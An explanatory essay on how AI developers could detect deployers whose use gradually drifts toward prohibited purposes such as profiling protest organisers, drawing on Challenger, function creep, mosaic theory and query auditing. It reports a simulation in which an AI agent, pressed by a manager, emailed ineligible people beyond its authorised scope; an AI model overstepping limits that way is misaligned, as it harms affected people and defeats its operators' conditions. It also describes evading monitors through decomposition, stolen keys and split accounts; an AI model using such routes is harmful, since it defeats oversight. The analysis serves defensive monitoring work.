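# Detecting gradual drift in how deployers use AI

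## What is gradual drift in use, and why can checks on single requests miss it?

Companies that train AI models sell access to other organisations, which use the models in products or for their own work. Drift is a gradual change in what an organisation uses a model for, whether or not anyone intended it. Much of it is harmless, as when a firm starts by translating manuals and ends up translating contracts. The hard cases move towards a prohibited purpose, which is one that the seller's rules or the contract forbid no matter which requests serve it. A customer can reach such a purpose by small steps over weeks or months, while each request, taken alone, stays within the rules.

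### Who is involved, and what the developer checks

The developer trains the model and offers access to it. A deployer is an organisation that uses the model in its own product or work, under the developer's terms. End users are the people who use the deployer's product. Some deployers have no end users; *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, mentions automated pipelines with no human user. The deployer typically writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each input. A request is one input together with the model's answer.

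Software sends requests through an API (a programming interface), and deployers can buy API access from the developer or through a cloud company. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the routes to Claude, and the route affects where any stored requests are kept. The developer may know little about the product that sends the requests. According to the changelog of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in November 2022 OpenAI stopped asking deployers to register their applications and turned to a mix of automated and manual monitoring. It requires advance approval for law-enforcement, intelligence and national-security uses. For an ordinary application, most of what OpenAI knows probably comes from the requests themselves.

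A usage policy is a developer's published rules on permitted and forbidden uses. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits inputs, including businesses on the API and the end users of their products. It forbids tracking people without their consent through their communications or associations, and compiling dossiers on individuals in order to surveil or harass them. It allows aggregated or anonymised analysis that does not serve a forbidden purpose. Rules like these depend on the user's purpose, which may not appear anywhere in the text of a request.

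Developers enforce their policies partly with per-request checks, which judge each request without considering earlier ones. Typically a classifier, a model trained to recognise certain harms, scores the prompt or the answer, and the system blocks or flags whatever scores too high. This suits what *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calls direct harm, where a single message realises a harmful intent by itself. Developers also combine scores across requests, usually by computing a violation rate for each user, as Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. But if none of a deployer's requests score as violations, its rate stays at zero even when the purpose of its use changes.

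The alternative is cross-request monitoring, the automated analysis of many requests together, over time or across accounts. It depends on linking (establishing that separate requests or accounts serve the same party) and usually on keeping some record. Some customers have zero data retention, meaning the developer keeps no prompts or answers after processing them. OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing safety systems for such customers evaluated each interaction individually, and previewed an extension that would examine several together.

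### Three causes

A product's purpose can grow without anyone planning it, as when a client asks for one more report, a manager wants better numbers, or a new employee reuses an old tool for a new job. Almost no one has measured this. The closest experiment is a simulation in Voroshilov's *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), which gave an AI agent (a model that acts through tools, here contact search and email) a routine job at a fictional Hong Kong asset manager. The agent had to email quarterly updates to existing clients who were professional investors and had consented to marketing. Over a simulated working day, a manager sent it six messages complaining that it had reached too few people. The manager never named an ineligible group or lifted a condition, and ended the most forceful message with "Use what's in the system and do what you can."

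The agent contacted ineligible people in four of fifteen runs when its instructions included the three conditions. It did so in thirteen of fifteen when the instructions said only that it helped with client communications and quarterly reporting, and in the worst of those runs it reached 220 people when 14 were eligible. In all thirty runs it at least searched beyond the eligible group. Nobody in the fictional firm told the agent to break the law, so the study is relevant to unplanned drift. The comparison is loose, though, because the widening took a day rather than six months, and the agent did it itself, whereas people would take many of the steps in a real organisation.

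The second cause is decomposition, the deliberate splitting of a forbidden task into requests that are each permissible. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) takes an example from a threat report by OpenAI staff, in which people seeking remote jobs under fake identities asked a model to draft cover letters and answer interview questions, both very ordinary requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian operator who split the work of building phishing pages and malware delivery tools into web-development requests that each looked benign. Claude refused nine in ten of the operator's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards performed less consistently once the operator spread the work across smaller sessions. If someone decomposes a task from the first day, the record may show a pattern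 but no change over time. A user who does months of honest work before turning to the forbidden task will look much like a deployer that drifted by accident.

The third is an outsider with stolen credentials. The same Anthropic report covers suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, who stole API keys (the codes that identify a paying customer's software) and used one of them for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Such thieves may have little interest in the victim's data. According to Business Standard (2026), they want the victim's existing relationship with an AI provider. The thief's requests appear under the victim's name in the developer's records, so the victim seems to have changed its business. The change will probably be abrupt unless the thief keeps the volume low. The remedy is also different, since the deployer needs a warning and a new key.

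Most published evidence concerns the second and third causes, because companies investigate attackers and write reports about them. No comparable set of cases exists for organisations that drifted unintentionally.

Several related problems have similar names. Engineers use "model drift" for a decline over time in the quality of a model's output on the same job, for instance because the inputs no longer resemble its training data. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report by Rao, Keller and colleagues from the US standards institute NIST, lists detecting model drift among the open difficulties. A deployer's use can drift even if the model performs perfectly, because the job changes. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) deals with agents that overstep their authority within one task, through steps that each seem reasonable. This can contribute to drift in a deployer's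 use, but it can also happen when the deployer's purpose hasn't changed.

Gradual drift also differs from a single conversation that turns harmful. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a user who meets several refusals and then gradually steers the model towards malicious content. A monitor that reads the whole session has access to the refusals, the rephrased attempts and the harmful answer at the end. A deployer whose use drifts may produce none of these, and the relevant requests may be months apart.

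### An invented example

This example and its figures are invented. A contractor uses a model to summarise residents' complaints for a city government. At first, the contractor produces tables of complaints about potholes and noise. In spring, residents also complain about how stewards and police handled marches in the city centre. The city asks who writes in repeatedly, and many of them turn out to be march organisers. Officials find the contractor's notes on these people useful before meetings, so they ask for more notes, then for updates. After 26 weeks, the contractor is compiling profiles of protest organisers.

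| Week | Request | A permitted use of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Summarise these 40 complaints about road closures. Group them by street and cause." | Planning repairs and diversions |
| 13 | "Which of these complaints about last month's marches come from people who have written before? List the names and what each person asked for." | Answering repeat complainants in one letter |
| 26 | "From these two complaints and four public posts by J. Marsh, write a paragraph on what she wants from the council, which groups she speaks for and when her next event is." | Preparing a councillor for a meeting with her |

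Each request has an innocent explanation, which is true for the first two. It would also be true for the third if the paragraph were for one meeting, but in the example the contractor files it with forty others and updates it every week.

The contractor sends 2,000 requests a day. The developer draws 200 of them at random and runs a classifier that records whether each asks about a named private person. This is a signal, meaning a measured feature of requests that need not itself break a rule. Over the 26 weeks, the share of these requests rises from 2% to 12%, and the average count in the daily sample rises from 4 to 24. If the rise is even, the share gains less than 0.4 percentage points a week, which adds fewer than one request to the daily sample, too small a change to notice by comparing one week with the last.

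To detect the change, the developer needs a baseline, which is a record of earlier or expected use to compare with current use. The developer must also trade off detection delay against false alarms. Detection delay is the time, or the number of requests, between the start of a change and the alarm. A false alarm is an alarm about a deployer whose use has not moved towards a prohibited purpose.

The end state is plausible. In 2026, Anthropic banned an operation that it judged, with medium confidence, to be the work of a contractor producing briefings on dissidents and diaspora groups for Chinese government clients. As far as the report shows, the operation had this purpose from early on, so it is an example of the end state but offers little evidence of how gradual drift could lead there.

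### Why a better classifier does not solve the problem

Even a better per-request check could not identify the week-26 request as profiling, because the same words from another contractor would be an honest request for a note for a councillor's meeting. A rule that sees only the text must treat identical texts alike, so it blocks the same share of the honest requests as of the profiling ones. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make this point about deliberate attackers, whose steps coincide with requests that ordinary users also send, and conclude that "better classification of the current request alone cannot resolve it." The argument does not depend on malice, so it also applies to unplanned drift. In a simpler example from Sumers and colleagues, a user who asks a model to click a button on a website may be testing an interface or running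 a click farm that defrauds advertisers.

The classifier can sometimes read intent from the wording. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI researchers sorted prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious from the prompt alone, though they acknowledged that intent "can be relatively subjective". *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests models on sets of prompts that keep the underlying task fixed and vary the intent. Both methods work because the intent has left some trace in the text. The contractor's week-26 request has no such trace, and a careful reader would classify it as benign. The system prompt may not help either, because the deployer writes it and the developer generally cannot verify it. If the drift was unplanned, the system prompt may still describe the model's task as it was in week 1, summarising complaints for a city.

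A stricter rule that blocked every request about a named private person would be no better. It would stop 40 legitimate requests a day in the contractor's first week, and it would exclude any deployer whose business is handling individual cases.

Some arithmetic shows where the missing information lies. Suppose one deployer in a thousand behaves like the contractor in week 26 and all the others like the contractor in week 1, at equal volume. Requests about a named private person are six times as common in the late pattern (12% against 2%), so a single one raises the odds that its sender is the late type from about 1 in 1,000 to about 6 in 1,000. A check that acted on this would be wrong more than 99 times in 100. Now take one day's sample of 200 requests, 24 of which name a private person. Treating the requests as independent, the ratio of the two probabilities is

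(0.12 / 0.02)²⁴ × (0.88 / 0.98)¹⁷⁶ ≈ 28 billion

in favour of the late pattern. Real deployers do not come in two types and real requests arrive in related batches, so the number itself means little. But the same weak hint that is useless in one request becomes overwhelming in a couple of hundred.

Checks on single requests are still worth keeping because deployers sometimes reveal their purpose in one request. Sun and colleagues admit a task to their tests only if each of its parts should pass a check that sees nothing else, so single-request checks fail by construction. Brown and colleagues likewise write that detecting misuse from individual prompts is impossible. But actual deployers can be less careful. The contractor that Anthropic banned had instructed Claude to play a public-opinion analyst serving the Chinese government, and an instruction like that can reveal the purpose on its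 own. An employee of the invented contractor might one day type "for the protest watchlist". How often deployers make such slips is unknown, because the published cases are the ones that somebody caught.

Even from the sample of 200 requests, the developer could learn only that the contractor's use has changed, not why. The share of requests naming a private person could have climbed to the same 12% if the city had merely asked for individual replies to residents. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a comprehensive picture of a person's life. He was writing about governments that buy commercial records, but the contractor's paragraphs on J. Marsh are data of this kind, and they may be assembled in a folder on the city's own server,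 which request logs don't cover.

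## How do organisations come to accept uses that their rules forbid?

In the invented example, nobody at the city or the contractor ever decides to keep files on protest organisers. Sociologists, safety researchers and legal scholars have tried to explain how organisations come to do such things without deciding to. Their cases come from spaceflight, military aviation, shipping and data systems rather than from AI deployers, and they mostly concern unplanned drift, not deliberate misuse.

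### The Challenger case

The best-known explanation is normalization of deviance, a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan. She developed it in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber seals (O-rings) in a joint of one of the booster rockets.

The space shuttle's design allowed no damage to the O-rings that sealed its booster joints. When erosion appeared on the second shuttle flight, engineers studied it, concluded that the joints could tolerate it, and kept flying. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which compares the losses of Challenger and Columbia, treats that decision as the turning point because it set a precedent. From then on, engineers took erosion as evidence that the joints were behaving as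 predicted. When worse erosion appeared and the shuttle still returned safely, they added the worse case to their record of what the joints could survive, which the board likens to "an elastic waistband".

In January 1985 a shuttle launched after three unusually cold nights on the pad, and engineers later found that gas had eroded the primary O-ring in a booster joint and reached the backup. They took this seriously at first, then reasoned that the backup was undamaged, that Florida was unlikely to be so cold again, and that better data on temperature could wait. NASA had already moved the joint to a lower risk class, and in the month before Challenger's launch it closed the problem in its reporting system. The night before the launch was cold, and engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F (12°C). They lacked the data to persuade NASA's managers,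 according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, and Challenger launched at 36°F (2°C).

Vaughan's *System Effects* (2005) attributes the failure to see the trend in the shuttle's O-ring damage to the pattern of information. A flight with damage would be followed by several with little or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Some incidents looked like one-offs, and others happened so often that they became routine. NASA did ground the shuttle for faults that plainly threatened it, such as a cracked fuel duct. But the engineers examined O-ring incidents one at a time, and each decision to fly seemed correct on its own. A check that assesses each AI request separately necessarily has the same weakness.

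Vaughan told Columbia Magazine that the archives showed NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and consistently followed it. She had chosen the case because it looked like misconduct. The official inquiry described production pressure and broken rules, and she expected to find that managers had knowingly taken risks. But nobody hid the erosion, and the staff believed they had done everything possible to make the flight safe because they had followed all the rules. According to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, NASA formally waived requirements that stood in the way, so a flight could depart from the design and still comply with procedure.

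Some later sources use the term differently. *Self evaluation tool*, a safety checklist from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, applies it to constraints that people have "consciously violated", which is close to the theory that Vaughan abandoned. The difference matters for monitoring because people who knowingly break a rule have a reason to hide it, whereas Vaughan's engineers wrote everything down.

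The analogy with a deployer is imperfect. NASA could waive its own requirements, but a deployer cannot waive a developer's usage policy. The city official who approves one more note on a resident may comply with every city rule while breaching a usage policy the official has never read. NASA also took a shuttle's safe return as a sign that all was well, whereas a deployer's only such sign may be that the model keeps answering. In that case, the developer's own per-request checks help to normalise the new use by passing every step of it, though this is an inference.

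### Convenience, pressure and new functions

Scott Snook, a US Army officer, studied an accident in which two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people aboard. In his book *Friendly Fire* (2000), he attributes it to practical drift, the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Rules written for a whole operation rarely suit any one unit's daily work, so each unit settles into a more convenient version and assumes that the others still follow the original. Practical drift can leave the official text unchanged because people have stopped working from it, whereas the engineers Vaughan studied kept revising their official judgement of what was safe.

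Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, gives pressure a larger role. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he describes work as movement within a space bounded by economic failure, an unacceptable workload and the limit of safe operation. People constantly try small variations in how they do a job. Management pushes them away from economic failure, and their own wish to save effort pushes them away from an unacceptable workload, so the variations add up to a migration towards the limit of safety without anyone needing to intend it. Rasmussen thinks that people practically never follow rules to the letter, and notes that civil servants can strike simply by working to rule.

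Backup protections make the migration harder to see. If a system has several defences, breaching one has no visible effect, so people gradually wear down the others. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Different departments and companies had made decisions about equipment, cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and docking that each made sense to those who made them, but no one could see how the decisions combined. He doubts that wider safety margins help much, since people adapt and use them up. He prefers to make the boundary explicit, so that people working near it know where it is.

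Research on function creep focuses on the system rather than the staff. The phrase usually means the expansion of a technology beyond its original purposes. *The concept of function creep* (2021), by the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops, defines it more carefully as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...". Koops places function creep among several known mechanisms, including small policy steps, spillovers from one policy area to another, and ratchet effects (changes that are easier to make than to reverse), and he names no single driver. The word "transformative" is important because a series of extensions can look like more of the same while the system becomes a different kind of thing. For example, a list of complaints about roads can become a list of people who complain.

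Koops's critics think he makes the phenomenon sound too exceptional. An essay from the AI Now Institute argues that taking on new functions is a normal part of how algorithmic systems operate, and that anyone who builds one should expect it. This argument has some merit for general-purpose models, which companies buy partly because they can be put to new uses. A new function by itself is therefore poor evidence that a deployer has done something wrong. The developer would need to know whether its policy forbids that function.

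### The idea in writing about AI

Writers on AI have borrowed Vaughan's term, mostly to discuss something other than purpose. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a 2025 blog essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, uses the phrase for a gradual over-reliance on language models' output, particularly in agents. He argues that models are unreliable and that companies that get away with trusting them risk mistaking the absence of an accident for proof of safety. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) connected the essay with prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that a model will read. In December 2025 he asked whether anyone would care about the danger while no headline-grabbing example had yet caused real economic harm.

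Both are writing about trust in outputs, which is a separate problem from forbidden use. A company might check every answer carefully and use the answers to profile dissidents, or it might use the model only to translate manuals and trust it recklessly. Rehberger describes the same mechanism as Vaughan, in which people relax the standard for the next decision because nothing has gone wrong so far. That mechanism could also relax limits on what the model is used for, but his essay argues by analogy and doesn't measure either effect.

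Vaughan's theory has been borrowed in this way before. In *NASA Revisited* (2006), she traced how it had moved from sociology into policy and public debate, and concluded that analogy had started the process. Analogies are useful for working out what to look for, but they don't establish that it is there.

### What a developer might see in requests

The predictions in this part are inferences from the theories of Vaughan, Snook, Rasmussen and Koops, who did not write about records of AI requests. The predictions have not been tested on deployers.

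If Vaughan is right, exceptions become routine. The contractor's first note on a resident would probably come with a reason, such as "for Thursday's meeting with her", because people tend to explain what they regard as unusual. By the tenth note, the reason may be missing. Later someone turns the request into a template, and a new employee who inherits it can't tell that it began as an exception. In the developer's records, a rare kind of request would recur at shorter intervals and in more uniform wording. Its share of all requests might rise in steps, levelling off after each one while people got used to it, and would seldom fall.

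The same theory implies that staff who think their work is proper have no reason to disguise it. A developer might therefore find the new purpose described openly in some requests, and might get an honest answer if it asked. Someone who deliberately splits up a forbidden task would be more likely to leave the purpose out. Openness is only weak evidence of which case it is, though, because deliberate abusers are sometimes careless or brazen.

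Rasmussen's theory implies that use should drift towards whatever saves money or effort, and faster when managers are pressing for results. System prompts would then lose conditions more often than they gain them. Suppose the contractor's system prompt tells the model not to name residents. Every refusal or less useful answer this produces wastes somebody's time, so eventually somebody deletes the line. Nothing bad follows, particularly if everyone assumes that an official reads the output before it goes anywhere. In Voroshilov's simulation, the agent overstepped more often without explicit conditions, which suggests that such deletions matter. Day-to-day variation in the requests could hide the trend for a long time.

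Snook's theory of practical drift implies the opposite about system prompts. If practice departs from written procedure, the system prompt stays the same while the work changes, and a developer that watched only for edits would miss the drift. To detect it, the developer would have to compare the prompt's stated purpose with the requests. Practical drift also tends to be local, so if several teams share an account, their requests should become less alike. For example, one team might still sort complaints about potholes while another writes reports on residents.

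Function creep would show up as new groups of users and new readers for the answers. The contractor's summaries go at first to road crews, then to councillors, and perhaps eventually to the police. The purpose of the answers changes, though the number and subject matter of the requests may not. The developer would notice only if requests mentioned the new readers or the deployer reported who its users were. A statement of purpose filed at the start would become false gradually rather than on a particular date.

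These signs also have innocent causes. Using templates is good practice, teams rewrite system prompts to fix bugs, and successful products gain new users. Together, the signs might justify a closer look at a deployer, but none of them distinguishes a forbidden purpose from ordinary growth.

### Is drift visible only in hindsight?

Once people know an outcome, they can find a gradual drift that led to it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board acknowledges this problem in judging the shuttle programme. The physicist Richard Feynman compared shuttle launches to Russian roulette, and the board answers that the comparison is possible only in hindsight, because a person playing Russian roulette knows that the gun may fire. Vaughan tried to avoid the problem by working from records of the time. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she used 122,000 pages of NASA material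 and 160 interviews conducted for the official inquiry, as well as her own interviews.

That answers half of the objection well, because it shows how the decisions looked to the people who made them. But it doesn't show that an observer in 1984 could have picked out O-ring erosion from the many other anomalies on shuttle flights, most of which caused no accident. A developer is in that observer's position. It can at least decide in advance what will count as an alarm, and then test the rule on deployers whose later history it does not yet know.

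A related objection is that researchers selected disasters and worked backwards, so they rarely studied organisations that began to drift in the same way and then corrected themselves. Vaughan thinks such drift may be more common than people imagine, but admits that less is known about cases where it was reversed. Her strongest reply is the Columbia disaster, before which NASA came to accept damage from falling foam much as it had accepted O-ring erosion. But this was a second disaster at the same agency, and Vaughan herself wrote the chapter of the board's report that draws the parallel. A computer simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift that Rasmussen described, which shows that his theory is coherent, but the pressures whose effect is in question are built into the model.

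Better evidence comes from business aviation, where researchers could look at ordinary flights. In 2014 a Gulfstream jet at Bedford, Massachusetts, tried to take off with its flight controls locked, and all seven people aboard died. The manufacturer required pilots to test the controls before every takeoff, which would have revealed the lock. Investigators found that this crew had skipped the complete test on 98% of its previous 175 takeoffs, and they asked the National Business Aviation Association to find out how common this was. The association's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) used anonymised data from 379 aircraft, covering 143,756 flights between 2013 and 2015. It counted a control as tested only if the data showed it moving fully in both directions.

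| Test before takeoff | Flights | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 118,375 | 82.34% |
| Partial | 22,458 | 15.62% |
| None | 2,923 | 2.03% |

Pilots fell short on more than one flight in six. The rate across the industry may well be higher, since NBAA estimates that only 1% of business operators have a flight-data monitoring programme, and those that do are probably more careful than the rest.

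The result is mixed evidence for Vaughan's theory. It supports the claim that skilled people routinely depart from a safety rule when nothing happens to them as a result. It also suggests that such departures predict disaster poorly, because this sample alone contained more than 25,000 in three years. But it shows no drift, since the monthly rate moved between about 13% and 22% without a lasting rise and was almost the same in the three months after the final accident report (17.58%) as in the period before (17.66%). Perhaps the crews had drifted earlier and then settled. In that case, a monitor that compared each month with the one before would have raised no alarm, and any monitor whose baseline adapts to recent use could miss drift in the same way. NBAA found the problem because it compared the flights with the manufacturer's requirement.

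### Does culture show in logs?

The theories are about what people come to regard as normal, which logs do not record. The flight data showed that pilots had skipped a test, but not whether they were rushed, had forgotten, or thought it pointless. A developer with a complete record of requests would know as little about the contractor's reasons.

Asking people can also miss violations. *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II*, a study of community pharmacies, relied on staff to report their own violations and warns that people may break a rule unknowingly when they are following the local norm. A deployer that had drifted a long way could therefore report no violations on a developer's questionnaire. Vaughan would send in outsiders trained to observe a workplace, and replace them every year before they too got used to what they saw. NASA could do that, but a developer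 with thousands of deployers could do it for a handful at most.

The objection is weaker than it looks, because a developer can notice that a deployer's practice has changed without explaining the deployer's culture. The developer even has an advantage over NASA's external safety panel, because it has the requests themselves, at least where its retention terms let it keep them. The panel was independent, but it inspected only occasionally and heard about a problem only if the engineers had already classed it as serious.

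Setting a standard of comparison is harder. NBAA could define a complete test exactly, down to how far each surface had to move, so it could classify every flight without knowing the pilots' attitudes. Usage policies are rarely that precise. Anthropic's forbids compiling dossiers on people to surveil them, but it sets no number of notes on J. Marsh at which preparing for a meeting becomes surveillance.

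## When do permitted requests add up to a prohibited purpose?

If Anthropic set such a number and counted the twentieth note on any one person as surveillance, a housing charity that writes up a weekly call with a tenant would break the rule within five months. The contractor could evade the rule by stopping at nineteen notes on J. Marsh and opening a file on her deputy. A monitor still needs something specific to detect, and the wording of the usage policies is the natural place to look for it.

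### Bans on content and bans on purpose

Some bans prohibit specific content. For example, Anthropic does not let users "depict or request sexual intercourse or sex acts", and a classifier can usually apply that rule to a single request without knowing who sent it or why.

Bans on surveillance, profiling and influence operations mostly depend on purpose. Anthropic's ban on dossiers, for example, applies to those compiled "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target". A separate clause covers building profiles from several sources and disclosing them to third parties without the subjects' agreement, but only "in furtherance of use prohibited under this Usage Policy". So although the clause seems to describe the invented contractor, who compiles profiles for a city, whether those profiles are allowed depends on the other bans. The rules on influence operations forbid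 concealing who sponsored a message, or spreading content through outlets that are only "ostensibly independent", and a request for an article about water prices contains no sign of either.

OpenAI's policy, in the version effective from 20 November 2026, prohibits attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" people's private information without their authorisation. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) similarly bans content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent", although whether a text tracks anyone depends on how it is used. Google may also make exceptions where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harm, and a classifier can hardly judge from a prompt whether they do.

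| Activity | Words in the policy | What a monitor would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Anthropic: "sex acts" | The text of one request |
| Messages to voters | Anthropic: "at scale" | How many messages went out, and whether they hid their artificial origin |
| Profiling | OpenAI: "without their authorization" | Whether the people described had agreed |
| Dossiers | Anthropic: "in order to" | What the deployer wants the dossier for |
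| Influence operations | Anthropic: "to hide that it comes from a common source" | Who controls the outlets that publish the text |
| Training rival models | OpenAI: "later used or supplied" | What happens to the answers afterwards |

When drift is unplanned, it matters whether a rule depends on intent. The officials in the example want to be well prepared for meetings, and none of them would describe the notes as surveillance. A lenient reader might therefore conclude that the contractor did not compile dossiers "in order to" surveil anyone. Anthropic's ban on tracking has no such condition. It covers monitoring a person's online activities or associations without consent, including "on an ongoing basis, or through analysis of previously collected data". Weekly updates on a protest organiser fit that description whatever the officials intended. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our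 Usage Policy* also forbids monitoring people's online activities without mentioning a motive. Bans like these are better for a drift monitor to check against, because it does not need evidence of an intention that nobody formed.

Prohibited purposes also vary by customer. Anthropic may sign contracts that "tailor use restrictions" to a government body's mission and legal powers, and OpenAI grants exceptions that "apply only to the approved partner, use, and conditions". The same six months of requests could therefore breach one deployer's terms and be allowed under another's.

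### How permitted parts make a forbidden whole

Sometimes permitted requests add up to a prohibited purpose through quantity alone. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as the generation or distribution of "scaled campaign messaging", so one letter in support of a candidate may be fine while fifty thousand tailored letters are not. Quantity is easier to detect from requests than any other aspect of a purpose, because the developer can count them. But the count can understate the scale of a campaign if a deployer asks for one letter and merges fifty thousand names into it on its own computer, or spreads the work over ten accounts and so looks like ten small customers.

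A few permitted requests can be enough to serve a prohibited purpose. One answer lists the groups that J. Marsh speaks for, another gives the time of her next event, and another names the volunteers who travel with her. None of these is sensitive alone, but a hostile reader can combine them to learn where to find her and who will be there. A developer can detect the combination if it keeps the answers, or notes on them, and links them to the same deployer, but not if one of the pieces came from a rival's model or an old newspaper. People who deliberately decompose a prohibited task have a reason to use separate sources like this. An organisation that drifts may do the same by accident, because it already holds files of its own.

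A deployer can also make an answer part of a prohibited project after receiving it. If a police liaison officer keeps the week-26 paragraph and adds to it, a councillor's briefing becomes part of a surveillance file. OpenAI's rules on training rival models explicitly cover answers that a customer obtained for another reason and only later used as training material. The developer can learn of such uses from the requests only by accident, for instance if one mentions who will read the answer. Otherwise it has to ask the deployer or hear from somebody else.

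The contractor does all of these things at once. A monitor could count the forty paragraphs and might work out how some of them fit together, but it could not see the folder.

### The mosaic theory

American judges have argued about a similar problem since 2010. Under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, the police usually need a warrant to carry out a search. Courts traditionally judged each step of an investigation separately. Following a car on a public road was not a search, because anyone may look at a car. In 2005, investigators in Washington attached a GPS tracker to a car used by Antoine Jones, a suspected drug dealer, and recorded its movements for four weeks. In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington held that tracking the car for four weeks was a search, even though tracking a single trip would not have been, because a month of trips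 reveals habits. In the court's example, an observer learns little from a woman's visit to a gynaecologist, but much more if she goes to a baby-supply shop a few weeks later.

Lawyers call this reasoning the mosaic theory. The name comes from secrecy cases in which the government argued that a foreign power could piece together harmless-looking documents to learn secrets.

The Supreme Court reached the same result in *United States v. Jones* (2012), but the majority relied on the physical act of attaching the tracker. Five justices, in separate opinions, took the argument about long-term tracking seriously. One of them, Samuel Alito, wrote that the line "was surely crossed before the 4-week mark" but did not say where it was. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) concerned phone company records that gave 12,898 location points for a robbery suspect over 127 days. The Court held that obtaining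 seven days of such records was a search and declined to decide whether a shorter period would be. Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting, complained that the majority had given no reason for choosing seven days.

The law professor Orin Kerr predicted this kind of trouble in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012). He argued that courts should reject the theory because no one can say when separate steps add up to a search. Courts would have to decide how long the tracking must last, which methods count, and whether to add together surveillance by different means or different agencies. An officer who begins lawfully cannot know on which day the tracking will become a search. A developer faces similar questions about how many weeks to consider, which signals to include, and whether to count two accounts at the same city together. Kerr preferred the traditional method, which he called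 the sequential approach. It judges each step separately, as a per-request check does.

Alito's sentence is a fair reply to part of this, because a blurred boundary does not make every case unclear. Forty files on protest organisers, updated weekly, are probably beyond any sensible limit. But a monitor that raises an alarm only in obvious cases will raise it late, when most of the files already exist.

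### Query auditing

Computer scientists have studied the problem in a setting where "complete" has an exact meaning. A statistical database answers questions about groups while keeping individual records secret. Suppose a firm lets its staff ask for the total salary of any group of five or more people, and someone asks two questions:

- What do the 12 people in sales earn in total? ($840,000)
- What do the 11 people who have been in sales for over a year earn in total? ($771,000)

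The new hire is the only person in the first group who isn't in the second, so she earns $69,000. Both groups are well above the minimum size, which is checked separately for each request. *The Tracker* (1979), by Denning, Denning and Schwartz, showed how to get around such limits by adding other people to a small group and then subtracting them.

Query auditing is the cross-request remedy. An auditing program keeps a log, and refuses a question if the answer, together with earlier answers, would pin down one person's value. For totals, the test is a piece of linear algebra. The program writes each question as a row of numbers, with a 1 for everyone the question includes and a 0 for everyone else. The answers expose a salary if adding, subtracting and scaling the rows can produce a row with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. In the example,

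(1, 1, …, 1, 1) − (1, 1, …, 1, 0) = (0, 0, …, 0, 1)

so the program answers the first question and refuses the second.

Even with an exact rule, the method has gaps. Two colleagues with separate accounts can ask one question each and share the answers, so the auditor depends on being able to link their accounts. The method also cannot account for what people already know. Someone who has seen the payslips of eleven people in sales needs only the first total to work out the remaining person's pay.

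Refusals can leak information too. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim showed this in *Simulatable Auditing* (2005) with an example that also works for salaries. Three people earn $150,000 between them, and the auditor has released that total. Someone then asks for the highest salary. It cannot be below $50,000, or the total would be smaller. If it is above $50,000, the answer would not reveal what any particular person earns, so the auditor would give it. The auditor therefore refuses only when the highest salary is exactly $50,000, because the answer would then reveal that all three earn that amount. The questioner can infer the same thing from the refusal.

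One solution is an auditor that decides whether to answer a question without looking at the true answer. It uses only the questions and the answers it has already given, and refuses whenever any possible answer would expose someone. The questioner could have predicted the refusal, so the refusal reveals nothing new. However, the auditor also refuses many questions whose actual answers would have been harmless.

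If a developer allowed nineteen notes on J. Marsh and refused the twentieth, the contractor would learn where the limit was. Someone splitting up a forbidden task could exploit that, perhaps by testing the limit first on a throwaway account. For an organisation that has drifted without noticing, learning the limit is more of a benefit, because Rasmussen advised making the boundary visible to the people working near it. The more serious difference is that a database auditor can calculate whether its answers expose a salary, but nobody has a formula for when a set of requests amounts to surveillance.

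### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon (the US Department of War) fell out over Anthropic's bans on using Claude for two purposes, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had already loosened its policy for defence customers, who could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and even for offensive cyber operations, but it kept these two bans. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused.

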